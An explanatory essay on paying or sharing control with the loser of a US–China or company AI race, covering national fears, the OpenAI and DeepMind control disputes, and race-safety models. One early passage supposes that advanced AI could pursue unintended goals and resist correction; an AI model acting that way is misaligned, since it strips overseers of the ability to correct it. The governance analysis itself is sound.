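# Sharing wealth versus sharing control as compensation for losing an AI race

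## Paying the side that loses an AI race

In an AI race, companies or states compete to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence first. A trailing side that expects to lose may still keep racing, and may cut corners on safety, because it fears the consequences of losing. One remedy is to promise in advance to compensate the loser with money, access to the winner's AI, or a say in how the winner builds and uses it.

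### Why second place could feel intolerable

In most industries, coming second is bearable. A company with a worse phone loses customers but can try again next year. AI may differ because of a possible intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability as AI systems improve AI. Each generation of AI would do part of the research behind the next, and because each would do it better than the last, new generations would arrive faster and faster. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that the same loop could run through hardware, with AI helping to design better chips and produce more of them. They write that the work AI coding agents already do in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this loop. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI experts in which more than half of the participants saw at least an even chance that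 technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

Such a speed-up would turn a short lead into a long one. Suppose the leader enters the loop six months before its rival and then works at ten times its old speed. By the time the rival enters the loop, the leader is ahead by five years of progress at the old speed.

The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else. States worry partly about their nuclear deterrents. Some analysts fear that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, could cancel an enemy's deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and others expect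 espionage to erode any lead. Sceptics also point out that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which would slow the process. These doubts are serious, but even a one-in-ten chance of permanent subordination would be reason for a government to give up a great deal to avoid it.

### How the fear of losing harms safety

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China. The first is losing, since at most one side can win and it may not be the United States. The second is war. A race would speed up the automation of military decisions, possibly including nuclear launch, and would leave each side unsure of the other's strength, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. A state that believed its rival was close to a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centres first. Rendall and colleagues doubt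 that a nuclear power would go to war over activity that looks harmless, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The third danger, which is new, is that people lose control of AI altogether because the systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and resist correction.

Racing makes loss of control more likely because developing advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. If one developer spends a month on testing, its rival can use that month to catch up or pull away. Theorists have modeled this trade-off formally. Competition shortens the time for safety research and draws money and staff away from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research between rivals harder. Even well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide for everyone.

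Responsible people feel this pressure too. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare the situation with the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". The three warn that officials who find second place unacceptable might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". Compensation is meant to make losing less bad, so that gambling on unsafe AI looks worse by comparison. The leader also gains, because it can slow down once nobody is close behind.

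One argument for racing starts from the same concern for safety. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the United States should compete hard, because a healthy lead would let it "cash in" some of that lead on safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not attack before the United States reached that point, and that Washington would use its lead for safety, which they see little sign of. A compensation agreement would also aim to create time for safety work, but with both countries' consent.

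All this assumes that there is a race to stop. Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that China is racing. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not, at least in public, talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. This evidence concerns public conduct, so it cannot rule out a hidden programme, but it is a reason to be careful about making offers. A very generous offer might convince a government that had been relaxed about superintelligence that it was hugely valuable, and a state that expected payment for stopping might speed up first to have more to sell.

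### Agreeing on terms before anyone has won

Timing matters because the trailing side has something to trade only while the outcome is open. It can agree to halt its riskiest development, not steal the leader's technology, adopt common safety rules, or keep supplying parts the leader needs. After a decisive victory, most of these concessions are worth little to the winner. The winner may also have little reason to keep its earlier promises, which is the commitment problem.

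If both sides still have a real chance of winning, another advantage of an early agreement is that neither has to admit it is behind. Both can promise that the winner will compensate the loser.

The compensation a trailing side will accept depends on its outside option, meaning what it can expect if it refuses the deal. A company with a good chance of catching up will ask for more than one that is about to run out of money. A nuclear-armed state that is losing the AI race can still threaten sabotage or war, so its bargaining position may be stronger than one would expect from its AI laboratories alone.

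The Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, is an encouraging precedent because the aid served American interests as well as those of the recipients. But the United States devised the plan after the war had ended, mostly for friendly governments, and did not have to persuade a rival to give anything up while the two were still competing.

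### The range of offers

Offers to the losing side range from a bank transfer to a right to block the leader's next system. A payout is money or financial assets, with no say over the AI. Access is permission to use AI models, chips or know-how, with or without limits set by the giver. It can include access to compute, which means the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the processing they supply. It can also include access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds a copy of them can run the model. Shared control gives the losing side a way to affect decisions about the AI, through votes, vetoes or joint ownership. The examples here are invented.

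| Offer | Example | Say over the leader's AI | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off payout | The leader pays $100 billion when its system passes an agreed test | None | Not once it has paid |
| Continuing payout | The leader pays over 5% of its AI profits every year | None | Yes, by stopping payment |
| Monitored access | The trailing side's hospitals and firms use the leader's best model on the leader's servers | None | Yes, by cutting the connection |
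| Access without limits | The leader hands over a copy of the model weights | None, but full use of the copy | No |
| Advisory seat | The trailing side's scientists propose tests for each new model | Advice only | Yes, by ignoring the advice |
| Votes | The trailing side fills four of eleven seats on the board that approves new training | Some, though the others can outvote it | Only by changing or breaking the agreement |
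| Veto | The leader may not release a new system without the trailing side's signature | It can block a release | Only by changing or breaking the agreement |

Some useful offers fit none of these rows. A leading state could extend military protection to another state, share early-warning systems and defences against biological weapons, or promise not to build AI with certain offensive capabilities. Such promises address a fear of attack more directly than cash does. They are also harder to check, because a government can immediately confirm that it has received a payment but can't find out how reliable a promise of protection is until there is a crisis.

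### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

Michel Justen, a researcher on AI governance, distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the relative power of giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes it. Monitored access to a model is benefit-sharing, while giving the recipient a frontier model's weights, offensive military technology or a veto over development is power-sharing.

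Money and medical technology might be enough to bring a state into a coalition with common safety rules, but giving up a national programme to build advanced AI is a much larger sacrifice. Justen argues that if China stopped its programme in exchange for benefits alone, it would have to worry that the United States could break the agreement and keep sole control of a powerful technology, leaving China with little to show for it. So the larger the concession the leader wants, the more likely the leader will have to share some control as well as wealth.

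Justen calls the distinction between sharing wealth and sharing control fuzzy, and money is the clearest example. Investing in another country's power grid is ordinary benefit-sharing, but a large, irrevocable payment is itself a form of power, because the recipient can spend it on chips, electricity, researchers or weapons. If the same sum is spread over many years and the giver can stop paying at will, the recipient gains less independence, and the giver can use the payments as leverage. Committee seats, nominally a share of control, also blur the distinction. If the leader can ignore the committee, a seat provides information and some prestige but barely changes the balance of power.

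Power-sharing also includes more than shared control. A state that receives a copy of the weights becomes more powerful but gains no influence over what the leader does with the original. Anyone assessing an offer therefore has to consider separately what the recipient could then do on its own and what it could stop the leader from doing.

### Who might make such a deal

The parties could be companies, the United States, China or middle powers. A deal is easiest between two companies in one country, because they can sign a contract that a court can enforce, within the limits that competition law puts on agreements between rivals. States have no comparable court to enforce their agreements. The US government also has the problem that private companies own the models and receive most of the profits, so without a close partnership with those companies, it might have little to offer beyond its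 tax revenue.

A middle power is a state with some economic or diplomatic weight but no leading AI developer. It cannot win the race, but it can help or hinder those who might, for instance by joining export controls or staying out of them. Taiwan, whose statehood is disputed, matters even without a leading developer because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The United States could offer it money and stronger protection in return for a secure supply.

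By late 2026 Washington and Beijing were talking about AI, but compensation was not on the announced agenda. In September they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, by 17 November, they had not announced a date for that month's round or said publicly which incidents would call for a warning. Two days later, in Shenzhen, Chinese President Xi Jinping urged coordination against AI security risks, and US President Donald Trump called for cooperation in "super intelligence", the White House's preferred term for AI, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)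 reported that Trump also opposed global AI rules at the summit and that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The two presidents were due to meet next at the G20 in December.

### What a designer or judge of an offer must answer

1. What does the trailing side fear losing, and does a company fear the same things as a state?
2. How large must an offer be before the trailing side prefers it to its outside option?
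3. Does the trailing side care only about what it receives, or also about how much its rival gains?
4. Would a payment leave the recipient dependent on the leader, and could any sum make up for that?
5. What made payment work when richer countries paid poorer ones to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer?
6. What exactly would the leader hand over (money, access, votes or a veto), and on what conditions?
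7. Would shared control make the AI safer, or would it mainly delay good decisions and spread dangerous technology?
8. What would hold the winner to its promise after the race is over?

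## What trailing companies and states fear losing

The main things a trailing company or state might fear losing are its income, physical security, sovereignty, values or political system, and ability to make its own decisions. Anyone designing an offer has to find out which of these losses the trailing side has in mind. A company facing bankruptcy and a government facing invasion might both say that they can't risk coming second, but a large enough payment would reassure the company and do little for the government.

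### Telling the five fears apart

The fear of losing income is the easiest to recognise. A company stands to lose customers, profits and share value, and a state stands to lose jobs, exports and tax revenue. A party that worries mainly about income will bargain over compensation and accept if the offer is high enough. If a company closed its most advanced research in return for a share of its rival's profits, that would be the clearest evidence that income was its main worry.

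A state that fears for its physical security expects that the winner could attack it, disable its nuclear deterrent or shut down its power grid. It will keep spending on submarines and cyber defence however much trade the winner offers. It will also give up something valuable in return for inspections or limits on the winner's weapons.

Trailing states fear losing sovereignty, which is their authority to make and enforce the rules on their own territory. A state loses some of it if a foreign company runs the AI in the state's courts and tax offices from servers under foreign law. A government shows this fear when it pays more for data centres at home than a foreign service would cost.

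A trailing company or state may also fear that the winner will use AI to entrench a dictatorship, rewrite other countries' rules or bring down their governments. One test of this is whether it cares who wins. If a government would accept an ally's victory but spend heavily to prevent an adversary's, it may be worried about its political system, or it may think an adversary is more likely to attack. Giving up profitable customers because of how they would use the technology is more specific evidence of a concern about values.

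Independent decision-making means being able to act without the winner's permission or goodwill. A country can lose this while keeping all its legal powers. Suppose its hospitals and army use a foreign model in domestic data centres, under domestic law. Ministers may still hesitate to oppose the supplier's government, which could withhold the next version. Some philosophers count such dependence as a harm even if the supplier never uses its power. A state that turns down the foreign model and builds a worse one accepts lower performance in exchange for independence.

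Refusals and payments are better evidence than speeches of what a party fears losing, because the party has to give something up. A minister may invoke sovereignty to protect a domestic firm, and a negotiator may exaggerate a fear to get a better offer. A refusal can also mislead, since the party may be holding out for more. And a billionaire turning down money is weak evidence of what a company short of cash would do.

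### The 2017 dispute over control of OpenAI

OpenAI began partly as an attempt to stop a rival from winning. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that he feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control AI.

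In 2017 the founders had to decide how much they would give up for that principle. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for compute. They and Musk agreed to set up a for-profit company but could not agree on who would own and run it.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and, according to messages between his go-between, Shivon Zilis, and the co-founder Greg Brockman, was fairly firm on owning 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. On 13 September he proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors, while Brockman, Altman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would hold three seats. The board would then grow to twelve and probably sixteen members, leaving Musk with a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

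Brockman and Sutskever were willing to let Musk have most of the control at first. According to Zilis's notes from August, they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. They wanted a guarantee that power would be spread more widely after two or three years, whatever happened to them.

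Musk's terms offered only an expectation that new directors would dilute his power. Adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so his appointees could have blocked the newcomers. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They feared that, despite his present intentions, he would not give up control when the time came. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on track to AGI, so a threat to resign would carry little weight.

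In the same email they offered to give up their shares and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. They also admitted that the prospect of getting rich had kept them from raising the issue earlier: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" Their fear about control came back when they thought seriously about what success would mean. A trailing side might likewise accept a payout early and regret it as the winner's AI improves.

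Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told them to either start something themselves or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and he stopped funding it until they committed to stay. OpenAI (2024) wrote that he then proposed merging it into his car company, Tesla, with an immediate budget of a billion dollars and more to follow. The team turned this down although it badly needed the money. Sutskever and Brockman had already objected to involving Tesla in the purchase of a chip company, because Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns could conflict with OpenAI's mission. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control.

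OpenAI also says it offered Musk shares in the new arm several times and that he declined. A message Altman drafted for him in October 2022, before the lawsuit, supports this. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, the following year. Brockman later testified that Musk disliked situations where he lacked control and had cited two of his earlier ventures, Zip2 and SolarCity, according to Slashdot's *Brockman Rebuts Musk's Take On Startup's History, Recounts Secret Work For Tesla*. This suggests that shares without control did not give Musk what he wanted. But he may also have declined because he was already extremely rich and because accepting shares would have made it awkward to criticise the new structure.

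Much of this story comes from one side of a lawsuit, although the emails were written at the time of the events. Some evidence also counts against OpenAI's account of its motives. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that Brockman wrote in his journal in November 2017 that the company could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it meant to become a for-profit benefit corporation months later. The court never decided who was right. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that an advisory jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

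### DeepMind's bargain with Google

DeepMind's founders faced a similar choice in 2014, when they sold their London laboratory to Google for more than $500 million. DeepMind could have stayed independent, but Google could supply the compute and cash it needed. 9to5Google, citing a profile in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale. The agreement was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and it gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might build. The account relies on one person familiar with the deal. If it is accurate, the founders sold their company but tried to keep Google from controlling its AGI.

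They evidently considered this protection insufficient, because they spent years after the sale negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofits. They reasoned, according to The Verge Today's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, that a single corporation should not control the powerful AI they were researching. Google replied that such a structure made no sense given how much it had invested. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reported that Google ended the talks in April 2021 and that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

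Before the sale, DeepMind's founders could refuse Google's terms and look for another investor. By 2021, Google owned the laboratory and was covering its losses, so the founders had little to offer in exchange for independence. They kept asking for it even though Google had funded them for seven years.

The people negotiating in both disputes were founders who had thought unusually hard about the dangers of AGI, and neither dispute was between two rivals negotiating the end of a race. Other people in the same companies cared more about pay. When DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's first recruits in 2015, OpenAI raised founding salaries by $100,000. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp". A payout might well satisfy a trailing company whose shareholders make the final decision, even if its founder objects, so anyone making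 an offer to a company should first find out who there has the authority to accept it.

### What the United States is trying to protect

American officials talk mostly about winning. President Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", and has argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). It is unclear from these remarks what a country would lose by falling behind.

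Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is more specific, though Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, competes with Chinese laboratories and has a commercial interest in keeping them behind. The paper argues that the countries that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for everyone. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people could refuse or make mistakes. AI could remove that limit, and China could export the technology to other autocrats. Payments from Beijing would not address this fear, because it concerns values and political systems.

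Anthropic also fears for physical security. It expects that a government could put a new AI capability, such as finding targets or coordinating drone swarms, into military use within weeks. Its example is its own model Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure.

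These fears are more believable because the United States and its companies have given up income. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China and lose customers as a result. Washington's limits on chip exports have also hurt American firms such as Nvidia and Intel. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay that opposes the controls, estimates that the disruption has cost the global chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars. A government concerned only with income would have little reason to accept that. However, Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls, which suggests that it will trade some security for sales.

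### What China says and pays for

Chinese officials complain most about exclusion. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. In 2026, after Washington accused China of extracting capabilities from American models, Beijing accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies in order to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". That September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and continued chip restrictions on China. The Foreign Ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, ABC News reported. The state-run *Global Times* called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

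A complaint about monopoly could be about income, since a monopolist charges high prices and takes its rivals' customers. China's spending suggests that it also wants independence. President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for self-reliance in AI, including its chips and software, and officials have discouraged Chinese firms from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. Anthropic notes that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and that its main chip programmes began years before the American controls. If the wish for self-reliance is older than the controls, lifting them would not remove it. A promise to sell China chips would be worth more with some assurance that a future American president could not cancel it.

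China also has reason to fear for its security, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find weaknesses in software very quickly. After its release, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had set up a Gatling gun. This is only one analyst's reaction, and Anthropic quotes it to support its own argument.

### If China is not racing to superintelligence

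All of this shows that China wants to be strong in AI, but not that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is, and the Cairo Review's essay supports them. It attributes the idea of a winner-takes-all race to policymakers in Washington, who came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. According to the essay, the Chinese companies with the most advanced models are civilian, have few or no links to the military and concentrate on practical applications. Officials in Beijing know of the American theory but have probably not thought through its implications. China's support for cheap models that anyone can download is consistent with this, since a government that expected one system to decide the world's future would probably want to keep its best ones secret.

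Anthropic disagrees about the military. It reports that the Chinese army buys commercial AI and has used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both accounts could be true, because an army can use a model that a civilian company developed for other purposes. Anthropic also sees signs that Chinese laboratories are starting to withhold their best models, which weakens the argument from openness. But it agrees that using AI throughout the economy and government is a high priority for Beijing. On balance, China seems to be competing hard to put AI to use, but there is much weaker evidence of a national effort to build superintelligence first.

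If that is right, offering to compensate China for losing a race to superintelligence would address a loss that its leaders do not expect. They would probably care more about access to chips, fair treatment for Chinese firms abroad and a role in writing international rules. They might ask for little in return for promising not to build superintelligence, because they would be giving up little. But the United States would also gain little at first, since the promise would mainly protect it in case China's leaders changed their minds.

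Such a change could come quickly. The Cairo Review's essay warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, the source of their chips. A deal made while China was relaxed about AGI would need terms for renegotiating it, or Beijing might abandon it when it mattered most. Any limit on the compute used to train the largest models would also need careful wording. If it slowed the AI used in Chinese factories and hospitals too, China would want compensation for losing something it values highly.

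Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage and thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Without a finish line, a promise that the winner will pay the loser would never fall due unless the parties named an event that triggers payment.

### Why middle powers want their own AI

*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) defines AI sovereignty as domestic control over the data, compute, talent and energy that AI requires. In its strong form, all of these come from within the country, while the weak form allows trusted allies to control some of them. The definition covers legal authority and freedom from dependence, and governments often want both.

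Most countries have settled for the weak form, buying American chips or using downloadable Chinese models. Several events have made that look risky. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 countries almost unrestricted access to American chips and capped the number that most others could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. Governments saw that their chip supply could depend on an American decision in which they had no vote, and that the terms could change within months.

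Trailing states fear losing different things. France has backed the company Mistral as its answer to American dominance, partly for income and prestige. South Korea and Saudi Arabia are paying for power plants to run AI, which makes them less dependent on foreign energy. Speakers of Arabic, Thai and Punjabi get worse results from models trained mostly on English, so their governments have a practical reason to collect their own data. Canada's worry is closer to physical security. According to Frazier, Canada and other allies have grown sceptical of buying American F-35 fighter jets that the United States would maintain.

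Frazier opposes the pursuit of strong sovereignty because it would divert money to military uses and make an arms race more likely. Most countries lack the talent or energy to achieve it, which makes middle powers easier to satisfy than China. These powers already accept some dependence in exchange for a good enough product, and might accept more if the supplier could not change the terms on its own.

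*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that a leader might bring in trailing countries by giving them access to advanced chips if they accept international safety inspections. American allies could also join a shared project to build the most advanced AI. The chips would help a country's income, but a country that feared dependence would ask who could cut off the supply and whether joining the project would give it a vote.

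### Which offers answer which fears

Most parties hold several of these fears at once, so a serious offer would probably combine entries from more than one row.

| What the party fears losing | Offers that could answer the fear in principle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A one-off payout, a continuing share of AI profits, or monitored access that raises productivity | The leader can stop later payments or cut off access |
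| Physical security | Inspected limits on military AI, shared defences and early warning, or a veto over the most dangerous systems | Secret programmes are hard to detect, and a crisis may be the first real test of a promise |
| Sovereignty | Chips and models that run on the recipient's territory under its own law, with a promise not to interfere in its domestic affairs | The recipient may still need the leader for repairs and new versions |
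| Values or political system | Votes or a veto on how the leader may use its AI abroad, or an agreement that lets each side keep capable AI of its own | The two sides may want incompatible things, and each may see the other's AI as a threat |
| Independent decision-making | A copy of the model weights, chips that the leader cannot disable, or votes and vetoes that it cannot withdraw alone | Copies can spread dangerous capabilities, and a veto limits the leader's independence in turn |

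## How large an offer must be to stop a race

Even an offer that addresses the right fear can be too small. How large it must be depends on how the trailing side values winning, losing to a rival whose AI is safe, and a disaster that ruins everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race based on these three outcomes, and several later papers extend the model.

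### How enmity makes a race unsafe

In the model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

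Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. To overtake, the trailing team has to set its safety more than 0.2 below the leader's, which is worthwhile only if it prefers a risky victory to a safer defeat. The leader can therefore raise its safety to 0.2 / *e*, where *e* is enmity, before its rival is tempted to undercut it. Making defeat more bearable for the trailing team lowers enmity and so lets the leader be more careful. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5 the risk is 60%, and with an enmity of 0.2 the leader can take every precaution and still win.

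Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race between two teams with *µ* = 0.5, which means cutting corners matters more than skill.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% | 42% |

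More teams make both situations more dangerous. Knowing about rivals' progress also adds danger, because a team that can see a close rival has a reason to cut corners. A leader that reveals its progress to get better terms may therefore make the race riskier.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. A payout to the loser, which they do not discuss, also lowers enmity because it raises 1 − *e*. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) calculated this effect for a pledge by every firm to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half the prize, and all the firms value the donations 80% as much as winning the money themselves. An enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.28, because the winner has less and the losers get something they value. The calculation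 assumes that the winner can divide the prize and exchange one part for another, which is reasonable for profits but doubtful for military superiority.

Later models also find that a smaller gap between winning and losing makes a race safer. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between pausing and racing at a 15% risk of disaster. Suppose the states are evenly matched and fairly sure what building superintelligence takes. If the loser gets nothing, the paper's formula implies that a mutual pause holds only if disaster is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, 0.8 times is enough. When one state is well ahead in the model, it may want to pause while the trailing state races to overtake it. An offer to the trailing state would be most useful in that case.

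In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modeled three companies and found that the contest for commercial leadership explained most of their excess speed. The probability of catastrophe was 75% when they raced, 49% when arriving early mattered half as much for winning the prize, and 12% when it did not matter at all. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts.

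### A worked example

None of these models gives the size of the offer needed to stop a particular rival, but simple arithmetic shows what it depends on. Suppose the trailing side values winning at 1, losing without compensation at 0.2 and disaster at 0. It has a 30% chance of winning. The risk of disaster is 20% if it races and 5% if it stops and only the leader continues.

Racing is worth 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.352 to the trailing side, and stopping without compensation is worth 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, so it races. For the trailing side to stop, the leader's offer must raise the value of defeat from 0.2 to at least 0.352 / 0.95, or about 0.37, an increase of about 0.17. These values measure how good each outcome is for the trailing side, so 0.37 does not mean 37% of the profits.

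The offer would have to be larger if the leader compensated the trailing side whether or not it stopped. A side that raced and lost would also be compensated, which would make racing more attractive, so defeat would have to be worth about 0.62 for the trailing side to stop. A smaller offer is therefore enough if the leader compensates its rival only for stopping, instead of promising that the winner will look after the loser.

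The offer needed also depends on how much safer the world becomes if the race stops. If the risk of disaster were 20% either way, defeat would have to be worth 0.44. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which a disaster hurts both sides equally and holding back does not make the rival's AI safer. The danger then has no effect on the decision to race, however bad the disaster would be. Sharing the prize does help, but for the winner to wait as long as would be best for both sides together, the loser's share must rise towards one half as the disaster gets worse. A trailing side that doubts the leader would use the extra time for safety is in much the same position and will ask for more.

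### Better odds and worse defeats

The next table keeps the same disaster risks but varies the trailing side's chance of winning and the value it puts on uncompensated defeat. Each cell gives the value that compensated defeat must reach, followed in brackets by the amount the offer must add.

| Chance of winning | Defeat worth 0.5 | Defeat worth 0.2 | Defeat worth 0 | Defeat worth −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
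| 10% | 0.46 (nothing) | 0.24 (0.04) | 0.08 (0.08) | −0.29 (0.21) |
| 30% | 0.55 (0.05) | 0.37 (0.17) | 0.25 (0.25) | −0.04 (0.46) |
| 50% | 0.63 (0.13) | 0.51 (0.31) | 0.42 (0.42) | 0.21 (0.71) |

A rival with a 50% chance of winning needs a much larger offer to stop than one with a 10% chance. If defeat is worth 0.2, a rival with less than about a 5% chance would stop without any offer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to deploy risky technology, similarly predicts that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard will hold back unless it catches up, while a very hostile one close behind the leader will cut corners.

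*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified AI race were drawn to unsafe development when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage. Their general willingness to take risks did not significantly predict their choices once the researchers accounted for race position and earlier moves. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a game, and governments may behave differently. If they behave similarly, a leader should not count on caution from a rival that has just fallen behind.

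The worse defeat is, the less a deal has to be worth to stop a race, because racing usually ends in defeat too. But the offer has to add more to the value of defeat. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain why a government might put that value at zero. If a state cares above all about its own survival, being at an enemy's mercy is as bad as human extinction. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. Since it considers these outcomes equally bad, it builds. But Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer mutual restraint if each could trust the other, because a race could also lead to war and destroy democracy at home.

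Armstrong and colleagues leave aside teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival win. The last column of the table covers this case. If defeat is worth −0.5, stopping without compensation is worth −0.475 with a 5% disaster risk but −0.4 with a 20% risk. This side is worse off when the leader's AI is safer, because its defeat is more certain. Warnings about dangerous AI would not persuade such a government to stop. The leader would first have to change whatever made defeat seem so terrible, which is more likely to be the threat of conquest or the end of a political system than poverty.

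### Would AI wealth make compensation cheap?

If AI makes the world vastly richer, the leader might be able to afford almost any payout. The technology researcher Eric Drexler argues this in his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. His argument uses diminishing returns to wealth, meaning that an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor. For illustration, he assumes that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same.

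Suppose two parties each own half the world's resources. If the total grows by 50%, a party that keeps its half becomes 1.5 times as rich, while one that grabs 90% becomes 2.7 times as rich. On the logarithmic scale, the second gain is more than twice the first, but the other party ends up poorer than before. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same two shares make the party 1,000 or 1,800 times as rich. Grabbing 90% then increases the logarithmic gain by less than a tenth, and the other party still ends up 200 times as rich as it was. Because grabbing could also start a war, Drexler concludes that each party does best to aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair.

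On these assumptions, the offer in the worked example would be very cheap. Suppose only wealth matters, 0 stands for today's wealth, and 1 stands for becoming 1,000 times as rich. Losing without compensation, at 0.2, then means becoming four times as rich, and the required 0.37 means becoming about thirteen times as rich. If both sides started out equally rich, the leader could pay the difference with about 1% of its winnings. A disaster would be worse than keeping today's wealth, so the zero point should be lower, but lowering it makes the offer even cheaper.

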